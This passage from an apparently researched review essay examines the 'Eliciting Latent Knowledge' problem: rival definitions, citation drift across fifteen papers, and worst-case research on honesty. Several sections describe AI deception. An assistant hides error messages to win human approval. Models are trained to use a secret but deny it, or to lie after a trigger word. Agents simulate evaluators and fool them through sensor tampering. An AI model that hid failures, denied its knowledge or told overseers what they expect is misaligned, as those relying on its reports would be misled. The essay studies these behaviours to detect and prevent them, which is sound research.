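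The rewards explain part of the difference. Since *s* averages 1, a model that can't see the label gets the same average reward for accepting a wrong sum as for rejecting it. A model that can see the label learns that rejecting gets more reward whenever *s* is below 1, which was half of the training range. Its training therefore already included evaluators who rewarded the truth, and the test only extended that trend. The researchers could set those rewards because they knew the correct sums. If nobody can detect a theft, no evaluator in training would reward the true answer.

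Harris and colleagues claim only that their method improves on ordinary training. They say a model might treat the label as a clue to the real evaluators behind it and ignore a description of an evaluator who doesn't exist. They think it would take such a description somewhat seriously, but they aren't sure. In the vault, every evaluator in training would be a person, perhaps with good tools. If the model were told that its next evaluator sees everything, it might answer as the most careful of those people would. The ideal onlooker defeated the first strategy in the 2021 report in the same way.

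## One wrong answer judged under six definitions of latent knowledge

Researchers define latent knowledge in different ways, so whether an experiment has elicited it depends on the definition. Part of the difficulty is that Christiano and colleagues used the word "latent" in two senses. In their opening question, about "latent knowledge of off-screen events", the knowledge is latent because the camera doesn't show the theft. In an appendix, the reporter reads a list of numbers from the predictor's "latent space", the usual machine learning term for a model's internal summary of its input.

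Friedl and colleagues noticed that the 2021 report doesn't specify who the knowledge is latent for, and they chose the person asking. They represent a situation as a diagram of variables, using the same framework in which they proved their impossibility theorem. A variable is observable for an agent if the agent has direct access to it when making a decision, and latent otherwise. For example, Neptune was latent for every astronomer until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846, although others had already inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus.

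A fact can be latent for the AI as well. In another example, a drone and its operator receive the same laser measurements. Neither directly observes the shapes of nearby objects, but the drone is much better at inferring them. Under this definition, a model can have latent knowledge that it states openly, because "latent" means only that the questioner can't observe the fact. Most of the other definitions require the model to answer wrongly or withhold the answer.

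### A burglar and four doors

An example with invented numbers shows how the definitions differ. An AI model predicts the sensor readings for a vault with four doors and answers questions in words. Last night a burglar came in through door C, and a guard saw him. The owner asks the model which door the burglar used, and it answers "door A".

| Door | How often the model gives this answer | Probability of "correct" when the model checks this answer | Score from a probe |
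|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| B | 5% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C (right) | 3% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| D | 2% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The probe was trained on other questions. Researchers also found a feature in the model's activations that tracks which door burglars use. Last night the feature indicated door C, and removing it makes the model predict the sensor readings less accurately. When the model has to choose one lock to replace, it picks door C in 95 of 100 trials, while a copy without last night's sensor data picks it in 25. But when the owner asks the model whether it has any reason to suspect door C, it answers no.

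The signs that Christiano and colleagues listed make a strong case that this model knew the answer was C. The question is clear, the two answers are very different, and a feature that tracks the door helps the model with its own task. The case would be weaker if removing the feature made no difference, but the model might still know the answer, because Christiano and colleagues didn't offer the signs as necessary conditions. They didn't expect a formal definition until somebody solved the problem.

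By Friedl and colleagues' definition, the door isn't latent knowledge, because the owner has the guard's report. The answer may still be dishonest. They call an answer honest if the agent considers it the most probable one given what it observes, whether or not it is true. For example, a football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report makes an honest but wrong decision. This standard covers only the agent's best guess, so a model that considered door A 40% likely and door C 35% likely could honestly answer "door A" without mentioning C, though the owner would probably want to hear about both.

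*MechELK* defines a model as having latent knowledge of a fact if the model answers wrongly but some linear function (a weighted sum) of its activations at some layer ranks the right answer above all other candidates. The model in the example qualifies if its probe is linear, since the probe ranks door C first.

The sampling test that Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used, one right answer in 50 tries, is much simpler. If the model names door C 3% of the time, the chance that it passes is

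1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78.

It would therefore fail about one test in five by bad luck. Guessing is a bigger problem, because a model that chose among the four doors at random would fail less than once in a million tests. The threshold makes more sense for the medical catalogue numbers that Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used. That catalogue has 18,961 entries, so 50 random guesses would include the right one about 0.3% of the time at most. The measure also works well for predicting how fast a model learns. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found that the model learned a fact in 1.0 passes through the training data on average if at least 10% of its samples had been right, compared with 3.4 passes if a lower but non-zero share had been right.

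### Ranking answers from inside and outside

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave the most careful definition of the six. They score every plausible answer to a question and pair each right answer with each wrong one. The model's knowledge, relative to that way of scoring, is

*K* = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

An external score uses only the probabilities that the model gives to its output, while an internal score may also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average *K* than every external score, by more than a small margin. In the burglar example, door C forms a pair with each of the three wrong doors. The model's answer probabilities rank one pair correctly, its own check ranks two and the probe ranks all three. The question therefore counts towards hidden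 knowledge, though the definition applies only to the average over a set. If the model's own check had ranked door C first, the question would show no hidden knowledge, even though the model's answer would still be wrong.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three language models with seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the right answer if it was missing, and had another language model grade them as right or wrong. The probe did better than the external scores for every model and every kind of question. Its *K* was on average 40% higher than that of the best external score. The difference was 57% for Gemma 2 9B and 14% for Llama 3 8B.

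The definition requires a comparison with every possible external score, but the researchers could try only a few. The strongest came from prompting the model to check a proposed answer, and its strength largely explains Llama's small gap. The gap might narrow further with a better prompt for that check, or widen with a better probe.

One of their real cases resembles the burglar example. They asked Gemma who makes the Volvo B58, a bus, and it gave a 76% probability to "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which made eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma's answer probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, its own check did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight. But the probe gave its top answer, "Volvo Buses", a score of only 0.465, so as a yes-or-no classifier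 with a cut-off of 0.5 it would have rejected every answer.

Sampling would give an uncertain result in this case. Gemma gave "Volvo" a probability of 1.2%, so a set of 50 samples would include it about 45% of the time. Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 tries.

The two approaches also disagree on other questions. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. Conversely, the samples included a right answer to about 44% of the questions, but choosing the sample with the highest probe score gave a right answer to only about 24%. Gekhman and colleagues suggested that the model may have guessed many of the right answers that the probe missed.

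Cywiński and colleagues judged latent knowledge by behaviour. They trained models to use a piece of information but deny having it. To confirm that a model had learned this secret, they gave it a task that depended on the secret and compared its performance with that of the original model and of a copy that had the secret in its prompt. The trained models did about as well as the copies. The invented model meets this standard because it uses the burglar's route to choose a lock and denies having any reason to suspect door C. If it admitted suspecting door C, its knowledge would no longer be secret, even if it still answered "door A".

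### The same question without the guard

Now suppose that the model is unchanged but no guard was on duty. The burglar again came through door C, but he altered the recordings to show him at door A, and the owner believes them.

| Definition | A guard saw the burglar at door C | Nobody can find out which door he used |
|---|---|---|
| The signs in the 2021 report | Strong case that the model knew | Works in a thought experiment, but the owner can't complete the check |
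| Hidden from the questioner | Not latent | Latent, but the owner still has to find out what the model believes |
| Some linear function ranks the right answer first | Latent knowledge | The owner can't apply it |
| One right answer in 50 samples | Latent knowledge, if door C comes up | The owner can't apply it |
| Internal scores beat external ones | Counts towards hidden knowledge | The owner can't calculate *K*, but can still read the probe's scores |
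| Used but denied | Secret knowledge | The owner can see the mismatch, but not whether the model is right |

The sampling test fails because the owner doesn't know which answer would count as a success. Fifty samples might contain "door A" 45 times, "door B" twice, "door C" twice and "door D" once, but the owner can't tell from these counts which door is right. The linear definition and *K* can't be applied without the right answer either.

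Gekhman and colleagues' probe can still rank the doors. If it ranks door C first, the owner might notice and become suspicious, so the probe is more useful here than the sampling test. But the ranking may not deserve much weight. On the researchers' questions, choosing the answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, so the chosen answer was still wrong about three times in four. The probe was also trained on questions with known answers, and its scores might reflect what a well-informed person would believe. In that case, it could just as easily have ranked door A first.

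Christiano and colleagues could apply their signs to undetectable thefts because they invented the thefts and knew what had happened. The owner can check whether the feature tracked the door in earlier burglaries, but not whether it did last night. Under Friedl and colleagues' definition, the door is now latent, and whether an answer is honest depends only on what the model believes. But they note that a developer may not be able to observe those beliefs either.

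The owner can observe the model's choice of lock and its denial, and use both as evidence. But the model may have chosen door C because of a mistaken belief. The owner would also have to think of the lock test, whereas Cywiński and colleagues designed their tests around secrets they already knew.

### A linear function for any answer

The linear definition is also too easy to satisfy when the right answer is available. *MechELK* gives four candidate answers and activations of 4,096 numbers as typical sizes. The model reads the question followed by each candidate, which produces four lists of activations, **h**_A, **h**_B, **h**_C and **h**_D. A linear function with weights **w** ranks door C first if

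**w** · (**h**_C − **h**_*j*) > 0 for *j* = A, B and D.

That is three conditions on 4,096 adjustable weights. Let *M* be the matrix whose three rows are the differences **h**_C − **h**_*j*. If no row is a combination of the others, then

**w** = *M*ᵀ(*MM*ᵀ)⁻¹**1**

makes all three products equal to 1, where **1** is a column of three ones. The same calculation produces a function that ranks door A, B or D first.

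In a smaller case, three answers lie at the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The linear function −*x* − *y* ranks the answer at (0, 0) first, *x* ranks the one at (1, 0) first, and *y* ranks the one at (0, 1) first. But if the three answers lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, no linear function ranks the middle one first.

With four answers, a problem can arise only if all four points lie in a single plane (that is, if they aren't affinely independent). Four points drawn at random from a continuous distribution in 4,096 dimensions have probability 0 of doing so. Real activations aren't random draws, but the points for different answers would still have to line up remarkably well for that to happen. Under this definition, a model therefore counts as having latent knowledge of nearly every fact it gets wrong, including facts it has never encountered, because the weights can supply the answer even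 when the model doesn't know it.

*MechELK* doesn't apply its definition this literally. It attributes 10.9% of its failures in one test to "genuine absence of knowledge", a category that would be almost empty under a literal reading. Its method also has a causal check, which keeps only features that make the right answer more probable when the researchers strengthen them. But the method uses the right answer to pick the features, choose the layer and run the check, so its reported average accuracy of 84.7% doesn't show how often it could find an answer its users didn't already have. A useful control would be to enter "door B" as the right answer and see how often the method elicits that instead.

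Requiring one function to work for many facts does not fix the problem by itself. Each question with four candidates adds three conditions. If all the differences are independent, one function can satisfy any choice of answers to up to 1,365 questions, since 3 × 1,365 = 4,095. *MechELK*'s set for the quirky models has 1,200 questions. If each had four candidates, someone could pick the "right" answers at random and probably still find one function that ranks them all first.

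Testing the function on questions that weren't used to fit it would expose this. A function fitted to randomly chosen answers should rank the right answer first on only about a quarter of new questions. Gekhman and colleagues' definition bars a scoring function from learning from the fact under test. They also removed the test questions from the probe's training data. For questions about marriages, they made sure that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse, because a probe that had learned whom one spouse married would already have the answer for the other.

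## What citing papers say about the 2021 report

Readers who want to trace one of these definitions to its source depend on what the paper says about the 2021 report, which is often no more than a sentence. Fifteen papers from 2022 to 2026 show how much these sentences vary. Three came from searching a preprint archive for "eliciting latent knowledge", and the rest from leads in the surrounding literature. The sample isn't random and probably has too many prominent papers and odd citations, so the counts below describe only these fifteen papers.

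Ten of these papers cover the familiar topics of probes, secrets and training. The other five are more varied. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI that makes predictions without having goals. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) looks for an internal sign of lying. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) repeats earlier experiments on a different kind of network. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well truth directions generalise. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (Chereddy, 2026) studies how a model represents two videos of bowling.

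| What the paper does | Number | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| States the problem accurately | 5 | *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*; *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*; Friedl and colleagues; *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*; Bengio and colleagues |
| Uses it as motivation | 3 | Farquhar and colleagues; Levinstein and Herrmann; Nyoma |
| Redefines it as reading activations | 2 | *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*; Paulo and colleagues |
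| Credits another paper with it | 2 | Chereddy; *MechELK* |
| Cites the report for something else | 3 | Bao and colleagues; Cywiński and colleagues; *Split Personality Training* |

Some papers fit two rows. Bao and Chereddy, for example, also describe ELK as reading activations, but the table sorts papers by how they treat the 2021 report.

The 2022 paper on contrast-consistent search accurately describes ELK as a worst-case problem in only four words. Friedl and colleagues quote the report's statement of that problem. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* leaves out the worst case but explains the direct translator and the human simulator, so its readers learn why correct answers in training prove so little. Bengio and colleagues ask how to make a model's outputs faithfully reflect its internal beliefs, which matches the broader of the report's two uses of "ELK".

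The citations for "something else" are less serious than the label may suggest. In their May 2025 paper, Cywiński and colleagues cite the report for approaches to eliciting hidden knowledge that researchers had "hypothesized" and still needed to test. The report did contain such approaches, but the citation leaves out that Christiano and colleagues had already rejected them as worst-case solutions. *Split Personality Training* reverses the order of events. It says that earlier work had found truthful representations inside language models, "motivating methods to elicit this latent knowledge", and cites the contrast-consistent search paper for the finding and the 2021 report for the methods, but the report came out a year before the finding. The sentence may only mean that the finding makes such methods more attractive, but as written it presents a theoretical problem as a response to an experiment.

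### How one definition spread

The redefinition in the quirky models paper is the easiest to trace, because its wording is distinctive.

| Paper | What ELK is meant to find | Source given |
|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues, 2023 | "patterns in an AI's activations that robustly point to the truth" | The 2021 report |
| Paulo and colleagues, 2024 | The same words | The 2021 report |
| Bao and colleagues, 2025 | "patterns in an AI's activations that correspond to the truth" | The quirky models paper, in the sentences before and after |
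| Chereddy, 2026 | "patterns in a model's activations that reliably track the truth" | The contrast-consistent search paper |

In the first step, Nora Belrose and her co-authors reused a description along with a method. She is an author of both papers, and the later one reproduces the quirky models experiment. Paulo and colleagues trained eleven quirky versions of Mamba, a recurrent network, which reads text while keeping a fixed-size memory. Probes trained on Alice's easy questions reached an AUROC above 0.70 on Bob's hard ones. The definition suits this experiment well, but the paper attributes it to the 2021 report without mentioning that the report's goal was a way to train a model, or that the method had to work in the worst case.

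In the quirky models paper, Mallen and colleagues call ELK an approach to scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't judge well, and cite the 2021 report for that approach. Bao and colleagues, who work at other institutions, change the wording and cite the report for scalable oversight as a whole. Mallen and colleagues cite work from 2018 for two earlier ideas in scalable oversight, so the field is older than the report.

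They also trained probes on plain statements and tested them on the same facts with a negation added. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, though any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success. In a control test on a smaller Llama with random weights, the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained network. They conclude from results like these that probes may be a promising approach to ELK. That's reasonable if ELK means finding patterns that match the truth, but if it means ruling out a human simulator, the results provide little evidence, as with the quirky models.

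In Chereddy's version of the definition, ELK has become a "field". The work on quirky models is a likely source of this wording, since Chereddy describes those models a few sentences later. But Chereddy cites the paper on contrast-consistent search for the definition, and that paper carefully distinguishes its own problem from ELK.

Paulo et al. and Bao et al. both keep the 2021 report's point that the hard part is generalising to questions whose answers people can't verify. Chereddy's version keeps only the idea that the model's output may be untrustworthy.

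### A problem credited to the wrong paper

The clearest error in the sample is in *MechELK*, which says the quirky models paper formally introduced ELK and proposed contrast-consistent search (*MechELK* calls it "Contrastive Consistency Search"). Both claims are false. The quirky models paper itself credits ELK to the 2021 report in its introduction and contrast-consistent search to its 2022 inventors in its list of methods. *MechELK*'s reference list includes neither source.

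It has other mistakes of this kind. It cites "Zou et al., 2023" for representation engineering, a way of steering a model by changing its activations. The name and year are right, but the entry in the reference list is a different 2023 paper with the same first author, about prompts that make models misbehave. For activation steering, it cites a study of whether models' written reasoning is faithful. The first mistake could be a mix-up between two similar entries, but the second can't be explained that way, which suggests that nobody checked the references against the claims.

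Readers can correct the error in *MechELK*'s history by following its citation to the quirky models paper, which cites the 2021 report, but those who read only *MechELK* may repeat the error.

### Which conditions the experiments keep

A paper can describe the problem accurately without testing something close to it. Friedl and colleagues and Bengio and colleagues report no experiments in these papers. For the other thirteen papers, the table below shows whether the method had to work without the correct answers to its test questions, which false answer competed with the true one, and whether the output answers a plain question about the world. These correspond to the first, second and fifth of the five conditions. Several entries are judgement calls.

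| Paper | Right answers withheld? | Competing false answer | Plain question about the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* | Nearly | None in the main tests | Yes |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Nearly | Alice's opinion | Yes |
| Levinstein and Herrmann | Yes | None | Yes |
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Yes | The weak teacher's errors | On some tasks |
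| Mallen and colleagues | Yes | Bob's answers | Yes |
| Paulo and colleagues | Yes | Bob's answers | Yes |
| Bao and colleagues | Not in the negation test | Wrong examples in some prompts | Yes |
| Cywiński and colleagues | Mostly | None, since the model only withholds a word | No |
| *Split Personality Training* | Yes | The model's denial | No |
| *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* | No | The user's wrong sum | Yes for sums, no for politics |
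| Nyoma | In part | The model's own lie | No |
| Chereddy | No | None | Yes |
| *MechELK* | No | Common misconceptions and trained errors | Mostly |

In the SmartVault example, the truth differs from what a careful person would believe. None of the thirteen experiments tests this, though the weak teacher's errors come closest. A human simulator, which reports what a person would believe, can therefore pass an experiment even if a false answer competes with the truth.

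Chereddy's subject looks most like the original example: a video model that may hold information that its labels leave out. The model labels two videos "bowling", although the ball hits the pins in one and rolls into the gutter in the other. The difference between the model's activations on the two videos grew from a size of about 75 at layer 5 to over 250 at the last layer, which Chereddy takes as a signal of success or failure. But any two videos differ in many ways, and one pair can't show which difference the activations reflect. For a similar reason, Chereddy dismissed a probe that told the two videos apart perfectly from the first layer, calling it a "fingerprint scanner" that had picked up superficial details. The experiment also leaves nothing to elicit in the 2021 sense, because Chereddy already knew the outcome of each video and used it to define the signal.

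Most of these methods take little compute, so they come close to meeting the fourth condition. *MechELK* is slower, taking about 3.2 seconds per question compared with 0.1 for a simple probe. No experiment can show that a method meets the worst-case condition.

### Claims of progress on the original problem

None of the fifteen papers claims to have solved the worst-case problem. Friedl and colleagues come closest to making progress on it by proving that a large class of training strategies can't guarantee honesty, but they say they offer no solution. Two other papers make claims that need closer examination.

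Nyoma calls a model that lies while knowing the truth "the central worry" behind ELK, and describes *Rift* as a handle on "the exact phenomenon ELK targets". The main experiment uses two copies of GPT-2, an early language model. One learned to answer correctly unless a trigger word came before the question, and the other learned only wrong answers. Nyoma then compared their activations using a measure called residual rank,

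1 − (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ₈) / (sum of all the σ's).

The σ's are the singular values of the table of activations, in descending order. Each measures how much of the table lies along one of its main directions. If eight directions capture nearly all of it, the residual rank is close to zero. In the smaller GPT-2, the residual rank averaged 0.165 when the first copy lied and 0.077 when the second gave the same wrong answers. Nyoma attributes the difference to a conflict between the first copy's knowledge and its output. In every pair of one honest and one deceptive answer, the deceptive answer had the higher residual rank.

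There are reasons to doubt this explanation. The trigger makes the first copy's prompt longer, and Nyoma acknowledges that residual rank depends on length. The check for length used a different model and compared lies with honest answers, so it doesn't cover the comparison between the two copies. It also lengthened the honest prompts by repeating "Note:", and repeated text should add fewer new directions than varied text. The second copy may also have had some knowledge of the truth, since GPT-2 may have learned some of these simple facts before it learned to get them wrong.

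Even if the explanation is right, the method addresses a narrower problem than ELK. It needs a pair of answers already known to contain one lie, and finding the lie doesn't produce a correct answer. When Nyoma subtracted the direction associated with deception from the activations, none of eight lies became a correct answer. A human simulator, which need not intend to mislead, may also show no such conflict.

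Bengio and colleagues claim less and engage more directly with the original problem. Their Scientist AI design includes a predictor that estimates the probability of statements in ordinary language. Before training, a separate process rewrites most sources as records of who said what. For example, "The diamond is safe" in a guard's log becomes "the guard wrote that the diamond is safe", and the plain statement becomes a hidden variable whose probability the predictor has to estimate. A user can then ask whether the diamond is safe instead of asking what a guard would write. This is an attempt to have the direct translator and the human simulator answer different questions.

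Whether it works depends on whether the predictor distinguishes a plain statement from a claim about what someone would write. In the SmartVault, nothing in the data would correct a predictor that gave "the diamond is safe" the same probability as "a careful guard would write that the diamond is safe". Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn the factual reading because a single fact can explain many separate reports, and they expect the distinction to generalize to subjects where the training data has few direct observations. They present both as premises that still need empirical support. They also concede that the method might never reveal beliefs the model can't put into words, which is close to the problem of ontology mismatch.

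They argue that their safety guarantee doesn't need ELK solved in full. It takes the form

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*,

where *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training loss, before training favours some over others, and *C* is how much training could increase that share. They argue that *R* is tiny, because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that *C* stays small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. This is aimed at a predictor that pursues a goal of its own. A human simulator is a different case. It needs no reward for causing harm, and it makes coordinated errors simply because it copies people who are all fooled in the same way. If training favours it because it fits the data, *C* might not be small. The protection against that comes from the premises about factual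 statements, so part of the original problem returns there.

### Why descriptions drift

In *Read Before You Cite!* (2003), Simkin and Roychowdhury studied how errors pass from one reference list to the next by examining misprints in citations of a well-known physics paper. They found 196 faulty citations but only 45 different misprints, one of which appeared 78 times. People rarely make the same typing error independently, so most of the faulty citations were presumably copied from other papers. The ratio of 45 to 196 is about 23%, and Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that only around a fifth of citing authors had read the original. The evidence for this estimate is weaker than the evidence for copying, since someone can read a paper and still copy its reference from elsewhere.

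Errors of meaning are harder to trace than misprints. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), Greenberg traced a claim about a muscle disease through the medical literature. Some authors had changed what a cited paper found, and others had cited papers that didn't address the claim. The ELK sample has mild versions of both. Bao and colleagues shift a reference from one approach to a whole field, and *MechELK* credits papers with content they don't contain. But fifteen papers are too few to show a chain of copying. The only step with a clear cause is from the quirky models paper to Paulo and colleagues, where an author reused her own group's description.

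In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt complained about a related habit, which is overloading technical terms by using words with established meanings for something else. One of their examples is "deconvolution". In signal processing it means reversing a convolution, an operation that blends neighbouring values as a blur does. Deep learning researchers came to use it for a network layer that doesn't reverse a convolution, so a newcomer who looks up the word may find the wrong meaning.

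"Eliciting latent knowledge" fits this account only partly. Like "deconvolution", the phrase is easy to reuse because its meaning seems obvious, and anyone who reads hidden information from a network could use it to describe their work. But deconvolution had a settled meaning before deep learning researchers borrowed it, whereas Christiano and colleagues used ELK from the start for both a broad goal and a worst-case problem. Later authors therefore had some freedom to choose between the two. Mallen and colleagues also stated their definition openly. The problem was attributing that definition to the report without saying what had changed.

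The report's form may also have contributed. It is a long online document that never appeared in a journal, and authors cite it in different ways. Friedl and colleagues give its Google Docs address, and Cywiński and colleagues give a shortened link. It may be harder to find in a scholarly database than the quirky models paper, whose title begins with "Eliciting Latent Knowledge". Its length also gives authors a reason to rely on someone else's summary.

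There is little evidence that authors misdescribe the report because it wasn't published in a journal or conference. Friedl and Cywiński both give the right authors, title and year, so a correct reference was possible. *MechELK* also leaves out the contrast-consistent search paper, which is an ordinary conference paper and easy to find. A better test would compare how often authors misdescribe the report with how often they misdescribe journal or conference papers on alignment of similar age and length. If the rates were similar, the form of publication would not explain the errors.

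## Research that kept to the worst-case problem

While the phrase spread, a few researchers kept studying the original problem. Some worked out what gets rewarded when training relies on fallible human judgements. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looked inside the predictor for signs of tampering.

### Feedback from someone who sees part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In this method, people compare pairs of an AI's attempts at a task, and training rewards the kind they prefer. In the paper's example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. A user who sees no error can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install the software or tried, failed and hid the error.

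Earlier theory assumed that the user sees everything and prefers attempt *s* to attempt *s*′ with probability

σ(β[*G*(*s*) − *G*(*s*′)]),

where *G* is an attempt's true value, β is how reliably the user picks the better one, and σ turns the result into a probability, as it did for the probes. Lang and colleagues replaced *G* with *G*ₒᵦₛ, the value the user expects after seeing only part of what happened.

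For example, suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and an untouched system 0. A user who sees the error values the attempt at −5. If the assistant hides the error, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the system is untouched, so she values the same failure at −1. With β = 1, she prefers the hidden failure to the visible one with probability σ(4), about 98%, so training on her choices teaches the assistant to hide errors.

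Lang and colleagues describe two faults. In deceptive inflation, an AI makes people overestimate its results more than the truly best behaviour would. In overjustification, an AI accepts worse results to stop people underestimating it, for instance by filling the screen with long logs. The researchers proved that, if the situation fully determines what the user sees, any behaviour this training favours over the truly best one shows at least one of these faults.

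Developers who know exactly what the user would believe after each observation can correct for it, and sometimes they can then recover *G*. In other cases, many different values fit the feedback equally well. Suppose the SmartVault's owner sees a diamond and always thinks it 99% likely to be the real one. Her feedback on that video can reveal at most

0.99 × (value of a safe diamond) + 0.01 × (value of a hidden theft),

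and one equation can't determine both values. Lang and colleagues cite the 2021 report for the view that accurate feedback would require asking the AI what it knows, and they note that nobody has solved that problem.

### When the feedback is always right

Friedl and colleagues asked whether it would be enough to give feedback only on cases that people understand completely. They used causal influence diagrams, which include the agent's decisions and rewards along with other variables.

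One such diagram represents the world as it is, and a truthful answer has to match it. Another represents the world as the agent believes it to be, and the honest answer is the agent's best guess in that diagram. The two answers can differ, but Friedl and colleagues proved that they are the same for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the answer. Rewarding such an agent for true answers would therefore reward honesty.

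Developers can't base a reward on facts they can't observe, so Friedl and colleagues added an evaluator, who rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's best guess. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an "evaluation simulator". The human simulator is one example.

One of their examples is an agent that judges whether code is correct, with a human engineer as the evaluator. They give no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the agent can find every bug, while the engineer finds obvious bugs but always misses subtle ones. The agent earns one point for each answer that agrees with her.

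| 1,000 pieces of code | Honest agent's points | Simulator's points | Honest agent's true answers | Simulator's true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data without subtle bugs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Training data with 50 subtle bugs | 950 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 950 |
| Later use, with 100 subtle bugs | No feedback | No feedback | 1,000 | 900 |

Theorem 5.1 covers the middle row. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every agent that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. For a yes-or-no question, the evaluator must be wrong more often than right on some recognisable kind of case. If the engineer misses a certain bug 30% of the time and the agent can't predict when, reporting the bug earns a point 70% of the time, so the agent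 does best by being honest. If she misses it 70% of the time, the agent earns more points on average by calling the code correct.

Theorem 5.2 concerns the other two rows. The engineer makes no mistakes on the training data, so a reward for telling the truth and a reward for agreeing with her would favour the same agents. The rewards differ only on later code where she would be wrong. If the training strategy doesn't distinguish between agents that do equally well in training, it may produce the simulator even though every label was correct.

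### What the theorems leave open

Theorem 5.2 depends mainly on the phrase "no preference". Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. The simulator is one of the agents that do perfectly in training, so a strategy that is indifferent among all of them may produce the simulator. The theorem gives no probability for this outcome, and gradient descent might produce an honest agent nearly every time, as the optimists in the 2021 report expected.

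*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves less than its title claims. Its abstract states the result for strategies that depend only on an agent's behaviour. But a strategy can reward behaviour alone without being indifferent, because gradient descent may favour some networks over others that behave identically in training. If someone showed that it favours honest ones, the theorem would not apply. Nor would it apply to a method that reads a model's activations and penalises the simulator for how it reaches its answers. Such a method may still fail, as the penalties in the 2021 report did, but Theorem 5.2 does not show that it must. Friedl and colleagues themselves suggest using interpretability to provide feedback.

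Theorem 5.1 doesn't depend on indifference, but it applies only to agents that earn the highest possible reward. Real training often produces agents that earn less. For example, the large models in the weak-to-strong experiments copied only some of their teacher's errors.

Both theorems also assume that the developers and the agent think in terms of the same variables, which rules out ontology mismatch. This strengthens the warning in one way, since correct feedback can't guarantee honesty even for an AI that thinks in human concepts. But it also means the theorems don't address what Christiano and colleagues considered the core of the problem.

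### Checking the reason behind the picture

ARC had turned to studying the predictor's internals well before this proof appeared. In November 2022, Christiano described ARC's new approach in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Mechanistic anomaly detection grew out of the 2021 report's idea of examining why a reporter's answers are consistent, which ARC considered its best candidate for a solution.

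The method starts from cases in which the diamond appears safe and really is. In these cases, millions of pixels in a good predictor's output form a diamond that looks consistent across several camera angles and from one moment to the next. Something about the network's weights and inputs must explain this very specific pattern, and ARC wants an automatic procedure that finds the explanation. In a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.

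When the predictor later shows a diamond, the owner tests whether the usual explanation accounts for it. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of the video. The picture stays the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. If he tampers with the camera instead, it no longer records light from the diamond. The usual explanation fails in both cases, although the video looks normal.

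Let *f*(*x*) measure whether the predictor's output for input *x* shows a safe diamond, and let E[*f*] be the average of *f* over the trusted cases. For a new input *x*\*, the method measures how much of the difference *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] the normal explanation accounts for. An input that looks ordinary can still count as an anomaly if the network handles it in an unusual way.

This plan could in principle work despite ontology mismatch, because it would not require translating the predictor's concepts into human ones. Researchers would only have to tell whether the usual mechanism is at work, without finding a variable for "diamond" in the network.

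Even in a carefully chosen set of training cases, the predictor may give tampering some small probability, so the explanation could include tampering as a reason. Christiano therefore sets a limit, ε, on the total share of bad reasons. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the training cases might then be the complete set of good ones. The owner rejects a plan if even one such set fails to account for the plan's reassuring video. The table applies this rule with ε = 1% to two invented training histories.

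| Why the diamond appears safe | Share where thefts are common | Verdict | Share where thefts are rare | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | Accept | 99.4% | Accept |
| A defence stops the thief | 9.9% | Accept | 0.5% | Reject |
| Someone tampers with the sensors | 0.1% | Reject | 0.1% | Reject |

Where thefts were common, a set without the defences would cover only 90.1% of the cases, so every permitted set has to include them. Where thefts were rare, a set without them still covers 99.5%, so the rule rejects a successful defence along with the tampering. That would be a serious fault in a system whose owner wants it to defend the diamond in new ways.

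Christiano hoped to reduce such false alarms by using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. When the diamond is safe, both readings depend on it, whether nobody tried to steal it or a defence succeeded. When someone tampers with the sensors, the readings have a different cause. The test would look for the common cause of the two normal readings. Whether this works depends on how the explanations represent causes, so ARC mostly set the idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

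### Sensors that fail together

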